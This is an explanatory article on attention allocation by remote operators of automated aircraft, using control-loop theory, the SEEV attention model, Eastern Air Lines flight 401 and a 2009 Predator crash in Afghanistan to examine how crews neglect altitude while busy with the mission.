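# How operators of automated aircraft divide their attention, and what happens when they are overloaded

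## What does the operator of an automated aircraft control?

A remotely piloted aircraft has a pilot who is not on board. Armed forces use them for surveillance and strikes, and civil operators use them to search for missing people, inspect pipelines and deliver parcels. People also call them drones, uninhabited aircraft or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, uses the term "remotely piloted aircraft", following the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

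On most automated aircraft, an autopilot keeps the wings level and the nose pointed the right way. The operator on the ground sets goals for the autopilot, monitors the result and intervenes from time to time. Engineers call this supervisory control. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that such control is seldom continuous, so the operator can share time between the aircraft and other tasks. This is the appeal of supervisory control, but the other tasks can take up attention that the aircraft needs.

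### A surveillance flight

A pilot and a second crew member remotely operate the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed surveillance aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while the second crew member operates the sensors and weapons. They work at consoles and displays in a ground control station, and a mission coordinator joins them when the job requires one. A complete Reaper system consists of several aircraft, the station, a satellite link, spare equipment, and the crews who operate and maintain it. The older MQ-1B Predator also has a remote crew of two, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator* fact sheet.

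The U.S. Air Force normally divides a flight between two stations. A crew at an airfield near the operating area launches the aircraft over a direct radio link, then passes control to a crew in the continental United States, which flies it by satellite until it returns to land. Each transfer of control is called a handover.

Suppose the task is to watch a stretch of road for six hours. Once the aircraft arrives, the autopilot flies the orbit. The pilot chooses the orbit's location, height and speed, and decides what to do when an air traffic controller wants the aircraft moved or cloud blocks the camera's view. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the road and, with the pilot, judges whether a van that stops there is worth reporting. Someone also has to check the fuel, engine temperatures and data link from time to time. If the link is lost, the aircraft flies by itself to a preprogrammed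 area until the crew regains control, according to *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022).

Controlling the aircraft and commanding the mission are different kinds of work, and the pilot's job description joins them with an "and".

### Three loops and a health check

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The person or machine that compares and corrects "closes" the loop. Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of a UAV as three such loops, one inside another, with a fourth activity running alongside.

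The innermost control loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable and holds its attitude (the angles of its wings and nose), speed, height and heading. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, treat this loop as the most critical, because an aircraft that goes outside its aerodynamic limits does not stay in the air. They describe the work as short-term and local. In practice, a gust may need a correction within a second or so, which is too fast for anyone to reason it through. They accordingly class the work as skill-based behaviour, a term from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen for responses that practice has made automatic.

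An autopilot usually closes the flight-control loop. Cummings and colleagues surveyed experiments in which one person controlled one or more vehicles. In every experiment, the researchers had automated this loop without discussing the choice. Some organizations still insisted that a human "fly" the aircraft. Cummings and colleagues attributed this to culture, since every UAV of the time already had the technology.

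An external pilot stands near the runway, watches the aircraft and steers it with a control box much like a model flyer's. This is harder than it looks, because left and right are reversed when the aircraft is flying towards the pilot. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that 47% of the US Army Hunter's accidents related to human factors happened during landing, and another 20% involved an external pilot's error on take-off. However, Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, reports that a separate Air Force study did not find a high number of landing accidents with such systems. He suggests one possible reason is that the study's data came more from operational flights, with more experienced pilots, and less from training. That would fit a skill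 that depends on practice, but nobody had tested the explanation.

The navigation loop surrounds the flight-control loop. In it, a person or a machine chooses the route, heights and timing, and keeps the aircraft clear of terrain and closed airspace. These decisions typically play out over minutes. Much of this work fits rule-based behaviour, the middle category in Rasmussen's scheme, though Cummings and colleagues do not place the navigation loop in that scheme. Examples include looking up the safe height for an area and applying it, or receiving a clearance and following it. People and machines usually share the work. The pilot places waypoints on a map, and the autopilot flies from one to the next.

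In the outermost loop, the mission loop, the crew manages sensors, payload and tasks, and a single decision can commit the aircraft for hours. Cummings and colleagues call this knowledge-based reasoning, which draws on judgement, experience and abstract thought. They believed in 2007 that automation generally could not supply these, so people close this loop, with any help the software gives.

Health monitoring means checking that the engine, the data link and the other systems work normally. Cummings and Mitchell call for continual supervision by a person, automation or both. But Cummings and colleagues draw the health monitoring loop as a dashed line, because an operator who is busy with other tasks returns to it only at intervals, and it becomes "a distant, secondary task".

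An undetected fault can pass straight into the flight-control loop. Williams describes how a Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, was lost in 2000 after ground handling had damaged its antennas. The aircraft was hovering at 500 feet, but its radar altimeter read two feet. On the command to land, it descended two feet, and the control system registered a touchdown and shut off the engine.

### Why the inner loops come first

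The outer loops depend on the inner ones. A camera cannot stay on a road if the aircraft is out of control, and a well-chosen route is useless if the aircraft cannot hold its height. The aircraft keeps flying if the camera fails, however, because the inner loops do not depend on the outer ones. This is the reason for the priority rule that the inner loop should take precedence when two loops need the operator's attention at once.

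The rule sets the priority of tasks, not the time spent on each, so a crew on a quiet flight with a working autopilot is right to give most of its time to the mission. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, hold that nobody can supervise several aircraft successfully unless the innermost loop, flight control, is fully automated. Flying by hand leaves little mental capacity for navigation and the mission. Cummings and Mitchell also suggest that an operator who has lost track of the situation may take anywhere from seconds to minutes to notice that an aircraft needs attention, though they offer this as a plausible range, not a measurement. A delay of minutes may be tolerable after a navigation error, but often is not after a failure of flight control.

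An outer loop produces a setting, which is a target value such as a height, and an inner loop makes the aircraft match it. If the setting is wrong, the inner loop can work perfectly and still take the aircraft to the wrong height.

Suppose a pilot wants 9,000 feet over hilly country but enters 6,000, with a 6,500-foot ridge ahead. The autopilot is in a hold mode, which keeps one quantity at the value the operator has chosen. The aircraft descends smoothly to 6,000 feet and stays there. The autopilot has reduced the difference between commanded and actual height to zero. Clearing the ridge depends on the aircraft's height above the ground ahead, which a simple height hold does not compute. The flight-control loop worked correctly, but the navigation loop failed when the pilot entered the wrong number. The aircraft will hit the ridge unless someone, or a separate warning system, compares its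 height with the terrain.

Williams describes a similar real case on the ground. A Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft that needs no hand-flying from taxi to landing, had landed at an alternate airport because of a temperature problem in its electronics. Its mission-planning software inserted a speed of 155 knots wherever two successive waypoints differed in height by more than a set amount, a rule the programmers intended for descents. Two of the taxi waypoints differed by that much, so the software inserted 155 knots into the taxi plan without the crew knowing. When the crew commanded the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated until it could not make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear.

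Williams's review also describes a Hunter that the Army lost after a maintenance crewman switched off the autopilot and forgot to restore it. The external pilot flew the take-off by hand and did not notice that the autopilot was off. The internal pilot, who works at a console and steers by dialling in a heading, an airspeed and a height, expected it to be working. He did not notice that the aircraft was descending and could not recover it before it crashed. The flight-control loop itself was open, so comparing the selected height with the actual one would probably have exposed the fault. The Global Hawk, by contrast, was accelerating to the speed set in its plan, and the crew could have caught the error only by asking whether 155 knots made sense for taxiing.

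### From the control box to the cooperating team

How much of this work a person does varies greatly between aircraft. In the 2007 assessment, Williams sorted 15 unmanned systems from nine manufacturers by what the pilot commands. To reach a position, an aircraft must fly a heading. To reach a heading it must turn, to turn it must bank, and to bank it must roll, which on a conventional aircraft means moving the ailerons on its wings. Pilots can give commands at different points in this chain. Automation carries out the steps needed to achieve what the pilot commands, and the pilot handles the rest. For example, a pilot who commands a rate of climb has to watch the height and stop the climb at the right moment. If the pilot commands a height instead, the automation stops the climb, but the pilot may not be able to choose how fast the aircraft climbs.

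All 15 systems accepted waypoints, the highest level at which an operator can give commands. Only the Hunter and the Pioneer let an external pilot move the control surfaces directly, and only during take-off and landing. Small remote-controlled aircraft that a person steers throughout the flight also belong at this hand-flown end of the range.

Control of Predator-type aircraft falls between manual and fully automatic. Williams lists the Predator in his accident review among systems that a pilot can fly by hand, but he later describes a stability system between the joystick and the control surfaces. Moving the stick sideways commands an angle of bank. Moving it forward or back commands a rate of climb or descent, or airspeed if the airspeed hold is on. The division of work between pilot and autopilot can therefore change during a flight with a single control input, and the pilot has to remember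 the current division.

More automated aircraft, such as the Global Hawk and delivery drones, typically fly a planned route from launch to return while a remote operator watches for exceptions. The most automated systems are teams of aircraft that divide tasks among themselves. Cummings and colleagues discuss one such project, a simulation of search munitions in which the vehicles detected targets and decided which vehicles should act, while a person set the goals. Those capabilities were not operational when Cummings and colleagues wrote.

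Most of the accident record comes from military aircraft in the middle of this range, which have autopilots and hold modes and a crew that works one aircraft at a time. That limits what anyone can infer from these accidents about a person who watches a dozen delivery drones and has no joystick.

### Levels of automation

The word "automated" covers several ways of dividing control between human and computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale that aviation researchers have since adopted. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves (management by consent), and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes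 it in time (management by exception). At levels 7 to 10 the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ in how much it tells the human afterwards, down to nothing at level 10.

Each loop can have a different level of automation. Cummings and colleagues condensed the scale to six categories and rated the three loops separately for each experiment in their survey. In the baseline condition of one UAV experiment, flight control was in the top category, and navigation and mission were in the bottom. In a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missiles, flight control and navigation were in the top category, and the mission loop was at management by consent. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are approximate, because they assigned them afterwards to studies with other purposes. Separate ratings are still useful. Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning a single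 level to a whole aircraft, which makes it hard to tell which loop's automation relieved the operator.

The scale fits some of this work loosely. For example, a pilot who draws a route for the autopilot makes a level 1 decision, which the autopilot then carries out without further help.

### The claim about Predator crashes

Cummings and colleagues maintain that crews do not always follow the priority rule, and that breaches of it have led to serious problems "exemplified by numerous Predator crashes". They describe two ways this happens. The workload, meaning the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited mental capacity, may exceed that capacity, so that the operator delays or drops some tasks. They call this state cognitive saturation. An operator who is not saturated may also direct attention to the wrong loop.

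The paper names no crash and cites no accident report to support its claim that numerous Predators crashed because their crews neglected an inner control loop while occupied with an outer one. The claim is plausible and comes from people who know the field, but it is empirical, and showing that a busy crew crashed isn't enough to support it. In each case, the inner loop must have needed attention while the crew was occupied with the outer one, and that attention must have been capable of saving the aircraft. A pilot who watches the right instrument but forgets what the joystick currently commands has made a different mistake, as has a crew that follows a wrong setting that no display brought to its notice. The word "numerous" also means little without a count of the Predators that crashed for other reasons.

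## How does attention end up on the wrong loop?

An autopilot that is holding height correctly gives the pilot nothing to do. The number on the display stays the same, no message appears, and nobody calls to ask about it. But the mission loop keeps giving the pilot camera video to watch, questions from the people who use the video, and new orders.

Operators tend to attend to the loop that demands the most attention, whereas the priority rule puts first the loop that the others depend on. When a pilot flies by hand, these are mostly the same loop, because a neglected aircraft soon wanders and the pilot has to correct it. Automation makes them differ, because the better the autopilot works, the less attention it demands, while the outer loops depend on it as much as before.

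This explains how a competent crew could neglect the loop that keeps the aircraft in the air, as Cummings and colleagues claimed happened in the Predator crashes. But "neglect" can refer to several different failures.

### Four routes to the wrong loop

Investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to code the human causes of accidents. The Air Force Safety Center's guidance on HFACS lists failures of attention management separately from slips in practised tasks, misjudged situations and deliberate rule-breaking. Dividing attention failures further helps when an operator oversees several loops.

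Cognitive saturation occurs when an operator has more work than they can handle in the time available. Suppose that within one minute an air traffic controller orders the surveillance aircraft to a new altitude, cloud covers the road, the data link drops out briefly and a commander asks for a description of the van. If dealing with all this takes the pilot 90 seconds, some of it has to wait, however well the pilot prioritizes. The pilot can easily skip checking the terrain ahead, because nobody asked for it.

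Channelized attention means focusing on a few cues and neglecting others of equal or higher priority. It can happen even when a pilot has time to spare. For example, a pilot might help the sensor operator follow a van through a village, and for three minutes neither of them checks the aircraft's height. The pilot never considered whether the van mattered more than the height.

In task misprioritization, the pilot does make that comparison but gets it wrong. For example, a pilot might know that the fuel is close to the amount needed for the return flight and that a commander wants one more pass over the road, and choose to fly the pass first.

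Lastly, operators can become inattentive because they feel safe, even when no other task competes for their attention. For example, after the autopilot has held the height for five hours in an empty sky, a pilot who checked the height every few minutes at the start of the shift now checks it every half hour.

Distinguishing these failures matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. Reducing workload helps an overloaded pilot, but it may give a relaxed one even less reason to look at the instruments. The failures are also hard to tell apart after an accident, since all four routes can leave the same evidence that nobody was monitoring the aircraft's height.

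### Where an operator looks after hours of reliable flight

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value, to predict where people look. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates a human operator at work. They give the chance that the operator will look at an area of interest (AOI), such as a display or a window, as

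P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display and its surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property steers the operator's attention.

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event catches the eye. In MIDAS it belongs to events, such as an alert, and runs from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for repeated flashing.
- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes and head. MIDAS divides the angle from the current point of gaze by 90 degrees, and anything further away counts as 1.
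- Expectancy (EX) is how often the operator expects something new there. The model uses the rate of events on the display as a stand-in, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Value (V) is the importance of the tasks that the display serves, multiplied by its relevance to each of them.

In a hypothetical case, a pilot is looking at video of the road, and the height display is 30 degrees to one side. The numbers below are illustrative, and all four weights are 1. The pilot considers staying clear of terrain four times as important as watching the road.

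| | Road video | Height display, flying by hand in rough air | Height display, after hours on autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expectancy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.47 | 0.47 |

When the pilot flies by hand, the height display ranks above the video. After hours of reliable automatic flight, a change in expectancy alone puts it far below the video, even though the pilot still considers terrain four times as important. The height display would rank first again if the pilot gave value more than twice the weight of the other terms, or if the display flashed an alert, which would add as much as 4 for salience.

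These totals only rank the displays. They are not probabilities, because they can exceed 1, and converting them into shares of looking time would require weights fitted to real eye movements.

A changing number does not necessarily attract attention either. Gore and colleagues point out that a pilot in a controlled descent expects the altimeter to fall at a constant rate. Since the constant rate gives the pilot no new information, they set the expectancy at zero. In the earlier example, where the pilot entered 6,000 feet instead of 9,000 with a 6,500-foot ridge ahead, the smooth descent towards the wrong height would look like any other descent.

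The model has done well in tests with crewed aircraft. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek compared it with pilots' scanning in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, and the predicted and actual distributions of attention correlated at 0.85. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, by Wickens, Goh and colleagues, a related model accounted for 94% of the variance in the scanning of 12 instrument-rated pilots. The pilots in that study did slightly worse when they received traffic and flight information on a display instead of by voice, because they spent more time looking down.

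Those results describe where pilots look over a whole flight. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended SEEV to address the harder question of whether a pilot notices one rare fault, and checked the extended model against 25 studies of how often pilots miss unexpected events. They attribute many accidents partly to events that were not salient and happened away from the centre of the pilot's gaze. A drift in height while the pilot is watching video is one such event.

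### The chance that nobody looks

A simple calculation shows how much the interval between glances matters. Suppose an operator glances at the height and terrain at random moments, on average once every m minutes. In a very short time dt the chance of a glance is dt/m, so the chance of no glance is 1 − dt/m. Multiplying this over all the short intervals in T minutes gives

P(no glance in T minutes) = exp(−T/m)

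In the ridge example, an aircraft that descends from 9,000 feet at 250 feet a minute reaches the height of the ridge after ten minutes. If the pilot glances at the height every five minutes on average, the chance that the pilot won't glance at it in that time is about 14%. If the average is every 20 minutes, the chance is about 61%. At twice the rate of descent, the pilot has five minutes, and these chances rise to 37% and 78%.

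The formula assumes that glances are independent and equally likely at any moment, but real glances are neither. A pilot who checks exactly every five minutes will never go ten minutes without looking, while one whose checks bunch together in quiet periods is more likely to do so than the average suggests. For example, a pilot might check every five minutes on average during the quiet half of a flight and every 20 minutes during the busy half. That is one glance every eight minutes overall, for which the formula gives a 29% chance of no glance in ten minutes. Calculating each half separately and averaging the results gives 37%, and most of that risk falls in the busy half.

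A pilot can also glance at an error without recognizing it. If the pilot recognizes it on only half of the glances, the effective interval doubles, and the 14% becomes 37%.

### Eastern Air Lines flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the next eight minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973). The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the light's lens assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain divided his time between helping him and sending the second officer below the flight deck to inspect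 the nose gear. An airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

Just under five minutes before the crash, the aircraft dipped. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which autopilot was in use, was enough to switch off the altitude hold. The autopilot would keep steadying the aircraft's attitude, and the only normal signs of the change were a light and a small "ALT" indication that went out. About 30 seconds passed before anyone corrected the first loss of 100 feet.

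The fatal descent began 160 seconds before impact, when one or both pilots reduced engine power. The NTSB believed they did so deliberately, to slow the aircraft, and that they probably looked only at the airspeed. At 1,750 feet a half-second chord warned them that they had left their selected height, but nobody remarked on it. About half a minute before impact, an air traffic controller saw a height of 900 feet on his radar display. He knew such readings were sometimes briefly wrong, so he was not alarmed and only asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back to the airport. Seven seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

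The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two more later died of their injuries. The only pre-impact fault the investigators found in the aircraft was two burned-out bulbs in the nose-gear indicator.

Saturation is a poor explanation for the crew's neglect of the aircraft. The autopilot was on, the weather was clear, and the four people in the cockpit were dealing with a faulty light bulb. Channelized attention fits the first officer, who was working on the jammed lens. The captain, however, was responsible for making sure that somebody was flying, and the NTSB found that he had not done so. A sense of safety probably contributed too, as pilots' testimony indicated that crews relied on the autopilot more than its designers had anticipated. Indifference cannot account for the neglect, because the crew's own lives were at stake.

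The accident also shows a weakness of the random-glance formula. If this crew normally glanced at the altimeter every 20 seconds on average, the formula would put the chance of no glance in 160 seconds at about 1 in 3,000. It is far more likely that the crew, occupied with the faulty light, had stopped glancing at the altimeter altogether. An average interval measured on ordinary flights would have been falsely reassuring. So would a measure of whether the pilots looked at the instrument panel at all, if one of them did check the airspeed.

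### Cockpit task management

Pilots have a maxim for such moments, "aviate, navigate, communicate". It means control the aircraft first, then attend to where it is going, then talk. A longer version adds "manage systems" at the end. "Aviate" and "navigate" correspond to the flight-control and navigation loops, and "manage systems" corresponds roughly to health monitoring. Airline crews have no separate mission loop, such as pointing a camera.

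In *Cockpit Task Management* (1991), Ken Funk, an engineer at Oregon State University, tried to replace the maxim with a fuller theory. He described the crew as working through an agenda of tasks, each with a goal and an event that makes it relevant. The crew repeatedly assesses the situation, starts tasks that have become relevant, checks whether current tasks are on course, and ends those that are finished or unachievable. It then ranks the remaining tasks and assigns people and equipment to the highest-ranked first, interrupting lower-ranked tasks if necessary. The ranking depends on each goal's importance and urgency, and on how the task is going and is likely to go.

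Funk used flight 401 as an example. In his terms, the crew failed to assess the status of the flying task, possibly because they had given diagnosing the light too high a priority, and they assigned everyone to that diagnosis. This describes the accident well, but his terms are so flexible that they could probably describe many accidents.

Oregon State University's *Cockpit Task Management* (1997) reports how Funk's group counted task management errors. The researchers read the abstracts of 324 NTSB reports on accidents between 1960 and 1989. They set aside plainly irrelevant cases, such as those due mainly to weather or mechanical failure, and identified 80 errors in the remaining 76. Of these errors, 35 concerned starting a task, 24 concerned priority and 21 concerned ending a task. The 76 accidents are 23% of the total, but they are also all the cases left after the screening, so the figure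 depends heavily on what the researchers screened out. The group did not claim that the errors were the sole or even the primary causes of the accidents.

The group then studied incident reports, which pilots and controllers file anonymously with NASA after a close call. It found task management errors in 231 of 470 reports, or 49%. The researchers had asked for reports of engine emergencies, flight towards terrain, and the approach and landing phases, so this rate doesn't apply to flying in general. In their preliminary analysis, the share was 19% for engine emergencies and 54% for flight towards terrain. The published counts are also inconsistent, since they list 133 incidents with a priority error but only 122 such errors.

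Errors in starting a task were the most common type in both sets. Crews started tasks too early, too late or not at all. The group warned that many of these may really be priority errors, since a crew that gives too much weight to one task may start it too soon or start the next one late.

To find out what causes these errors, the researchers ran a simulator experiment with joysticks and personal computers. Eight people took part in the final runs, most of them engineering students with no flying experience. When the scenario demanded more looking, handling and thinking, they started tasks late and more often put them in the wrong order. They also put tasks in the wrong order more often when a more complicated route was combined with more simultaneous tasks. Overall flight-path error did not change significantly. The experiment supports the link between workload and misprioritization, but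 with only eight participants, mostly novices, it cannot show how large the link is for professional crews.

### Does the inner loop always come first?

The counts depend on a judgement about which task should have come first, and the maxim is not always a good guide to that. In *Flight Crew Task Management in Non-Normal Situations*, Schutte and Trujillo tested it on 16 airline pilots in a NASA simulator. Each acted as captain on a flight over the ocean while a first officer working with the researchers flew the aircraft. A large fuel leak then developed near one engine, downstream of the fuel-flow sensor, so the gauge read normally while the engine lost thrust. The pilots had no checklist for this. The best response was to shut down the engine and divert to the nearest suitable airport.

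Nine pilots shut the engine down and seven did not. All seven had organized their work in the strict order of the maxim, with aircraft systems last. Only one other pilot worked in that order, and he shut the engine down but misdiagnosed the fault. The four who worked first on whatever they thought most threatening all shut it down, taking 57 minutes on average, compared with 89 for the three whose attention followed the latest event or interruption.

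The four pilots who worked by severity still used the maxim's order to monitor the flight. They checked that the aircraft was under control, on course and in contact, and then returned to the leak. The checks sometimes also helped with the diagnosis. For instance, some pilots saw that the rudder was compensating for uneven thrust, which confirmed to them that the problem was real and not a faulty sensor.

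The experiment put the maxim at a disadvantage, because the fault was in the category that the maxim puts last and somebody else was flying. A lone drone operator has no first officer to take over the flying. Schutte and Trujillo also classified the strategies themselves after reviewing the recordings and scores, without independent raters, and they acknowledged that a problem with traffic or weather might favour the strict order. The distinction between what to check first and what to work on first is still useful.

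An outer-loop task can need attention before an inner-loop task if its deadline is sooner. Suppose the aircraft is drifting towards high ground that it will reach in 12 minutes, and correcting its height takes 20 seconds. The van will leave the camera's view in 40 seconds, and keeping it in view takes 30 seconds of work. An operator who always puts the inner loop first will correct the height and lose the van, because the two tasks together take 50 seconds. An operator who starts with the van can keep it in view and still correct the height with more than 11 minutes to spare.

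But to choose the better order, the operator has to know about the 12 minutes, which means checking the height and the terrain. The deadline for the van is visible on the video, so an operator who ranks tasks by visible deadlines will always favour the mission. Operators can also misjudge how long a task will take. The crew of flight 401 spent about four minutes on the light. Overrunning by four minutes would be harmless if the operator had 12 minutes to spare, but fatal if there were only two.

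The strict rule therefore makes most sense when time is very short or unknown, as it often is after a failure of flight control. Otherwise the operator should check the inner loops first, then rank the work by time left and consequence, and recheck the inner loops within a set time. Funk's theory allows for this because it ranks tasks by urgency and likely progress as well as importance. Direct evidence for combining regular checks with ranking is limited, since it comes mainly from the four pilots in Schutte and Trujillo's simulator.

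### Risking an aircraft with nobody aboard

The maxim comes from aircraft in which losing control kills the crew. When nobody is aboard, operators might reasonably accept some risk to the aircraft for an urgent mission. For example, if a drone has just found a swimmer in difficulty, most people would accept an added one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the drone to keep its camera on the swimmer for two more minutes.

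Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, made this kind of trade explicit in a simulated search of a building by ground robots. An operator had eight minutes to collect tokens, and the score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. Under that rule, sending in a robot with a 60% chance of returning with a token and a 40% chance of being lost raises the expected score. If each lost robot subtracted ten points instead of one, the same decision would lower it.

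With eight robots, the 16 participants managed the trade-off poorly. They tended to send in more than they could use, then spent the last minute trying to get them out, and they lost more robots than with smaller teams. Crandall and colleagues also used a model to calculate which robot should get attention first, and allowed the order to change from minute to minute. They concluded that such calculations should inform operators' choices but not determine them, because small changes in conditions can make the model wrong.

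With a real aircraft, it is much harder to decide how much crash risk to accept for the sake of the mission. A crash can kill people on the ground, and a drone that strays from its height can endanger other aircraft. Losing the aircraft usually ends the mission too, so the crew may lose the only camera that had found the swimmer. Attending to the mission first is worth the risk only if G is greater than p × L, where G is the value of what the crew gains by doing so, p is the added chance of a crash, and L is the total loss a crash would cause. L is smaller when nobody is aboard, but it may still be very large over a crowded beach.

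The argument also covers only risks that the crew knows it is taking. If a pilot checks the height, estimates the time left and decides to stay with the swimmer, others can defend or criticize that choice. But a pilot who has not looked at the height for ten minutes has no estimate of p, so the urgency of the mission cannot justify the risk.

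## What happened when crews watched the mission or the position and not the height?

On 3 October 2009, a Predator in Afghanistan crashed after flying for 13 minutes towards mountains higher than its altitude while its crew caught up on an urgent mission. Cummings and colleagues had written about Predator crashes two years earlier, so they could not have been referring to this one. The crash can still be used to test their explanation, because investigators established how high the aircraft was, what the crew was attending to and who had noticed the danger.

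### The Predator crash in Afghanistan

The aircraft took off from Kandahar at 03:53 UTC on a reconnaissance mission, and crews in California flew it by satellite. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*, the crew then in control received a top-priority order to support American and Afghan troops under attack at two remote outposts. Several American troops died in the attacks. The fighting was in high mountains, about 90 minutes' flight to the northeast.

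The pilot asked for and received clearance to fly there at 15,000 feet above sea level. Thunderstorms forced him west of the direct route. He asked to climb to 16,000 feet to stay clear of other aircraft over the battle, but air traffic control did not answer. By the time the next crew took over, the aircraft was within ten miles of several peaks, the highest about 18,000 feet. The minimum safe altitude, which leaves at least 2,000 feet above the highest obstacle, was therefore about 20,000 feet. According to the investigators, the aircraft was 5,200 feet below that altitude.

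The new crew took control at about 09:05, just after two in the morning in California. The outgoing pilot had circled once during the changeover briefing and then headed northwest. The incoming pilot turned northeast, towards the outposts and the higher ground, and stayed at 15,000 feet. The outgoing crew remained in the ground control station to watch because the mission was urgent.

The incoming pilot and sensor operator read up on the mission and looked for a way past the storms to the east. The pilot also read chat messages and checked the aircraft's systems. He had nearly 3,700 flying hours, but only 147 on the Predator. He usually spent the first 15 to 30 minutes of a shift getting familiar with the situation this way, but the aircraft reached the mountain less than 14 minutes into this one.

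At 09:14 the aircraft entered moderate to severe turbulence, which lasted for the rest of the flight. At about 09:18 the crew realized that the surrounding ground was higher than the aircraft. Roughly 30 seconds before impact, the pilot began a right turn to reverse course. The aircraft had turned only 58 degrees when it hit a mountain nearly 17,000 feet high at 09:18:41. Visibility in the area was unrestricted.

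### Which loop did the crew neglect?

The table divides the last 13 minutes between the loops. It splits navigation in two, because the crew was doing one half of it.

| Loop | State of the loop | What the incoming crew was doing about it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Height, speed and heading holds on and working | Leaving it to the autopilot |
| Navigation, over the map | Storms to the east, outposts to the northeast | Planning a way past the storms |
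| Navigation, height | 15,000 feet, with higher ground ahead | Nothing until the last 30 to 40 seconds |
| Mission | Troops under attack | Reading messages, studying the fighting |
| Health monitoring | Aircraft systems normal | Reviewing the systems |

The flight-control loop worked correctly, as it did in the earlier ridge example, but this time nobody had entered a wrong number by mistake. The outgoing pilot had chosen 15,000 feet partly because of the weather. The investigators judged that the weather no longer mattered once the new pilot took over, but he stayed at that height and turned towards the mountains.

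The crash fits the claim that crews neglect an inner loop when busy with an outer one, if navigation counts as the inner loop. Attention to height could also have saved the aircraft. From 09:05, a climb of about 150 feet a minute would have brought it level with the summit it hit, and about 400 feet a minute to the minimum safe altitude. If the aircraft could not climb that fast, or air traffic control still did not answer, the pilot could have circled over lower ground.

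### What the board found

The U.S. Air Force board named two causes. One was channelized attention, mainly the incoming pilot's. The other was inattention by both pilots, which the board attributed to a perceived absence of threat. A crew can be absorbed in its mission and complacent about the aircraft's height at the same time. The incoming pilot's comments support this reading. He believed that his predecessor had brought the aircraft through the bad weather and left it in a safe position.

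The finding fits the outgoing pilot less well. According to the same report, he was concerned about the rising terrain, which is hard to reconcile with perceiving no threat. The Air Force's short public statement, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, nonetheless attributed channelized attention to the pilots of both crews, so anyone counting causes from such statements would put the outgoing pilot in the wrong category.

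The board added 12 contributory factors, including task misprioritization, complacency, poor planning and a failure of the people in the station to check one another. Some of the factors overlap heavily, and two amount to the same one, that both crews wrongly thought the height was adequate. The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

Two of the displays showed the aircraft's position on aviation charts, which also give the maximum elevation in each area. The crew had the information it needed, but had to find the figure on a chart and compare it with the aircraft's height. A printed elevation does not change or flash as an aircraft gets closer, so it has little salience in the SEEV model.

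Besides looking at the height, the pilots needed to judge whether it was safe. During the flight they reviewed or updated the preprogrammed route for a lost link, but they left its height at 9,000 feet throughout and did not ask whether that was high enough. If the link had failed among those peaks, the Air Force would probably have lost the aircraft anyway. The pilots also misjudged how high they needed to climb, since 16,000 feet would still have been below the top of the mountain.

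### The disputed warning

The outgoing sensor operator had noticed the problem too. He remembered telling his successor several times that the aircraft was lower than the ground ahead, and getting a nod and a raised hand in reply. The successor remembered telling the pilot to turn south as soon as he first heard a warning. The board did not settle how many warnings there had been. Both men may have been honest, because someone absorbed in reports of a battle can nod without taking in what he has heard.

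Either the outgoing pilot did not make his own concern about the terrain clear, or the new pilot missed it. The outgoing sensor operator never told the new pilot about the terrain directly. In either case, nobody raised it with the new pilot during his first 13 minutes in control.

This weakens the case for overload. The new crew had a lot to do, with an unfamiliar mission, storms, turbulence and a pilot fairly new to the aircraft. But at least four people were in the station, and one of them could have compared the height with the chart in a few seconds. No crew member reported excessive stress or pressure, and the board did not list overload among its factors. Channelized attention is the better description, though the workload probably made it more likely.

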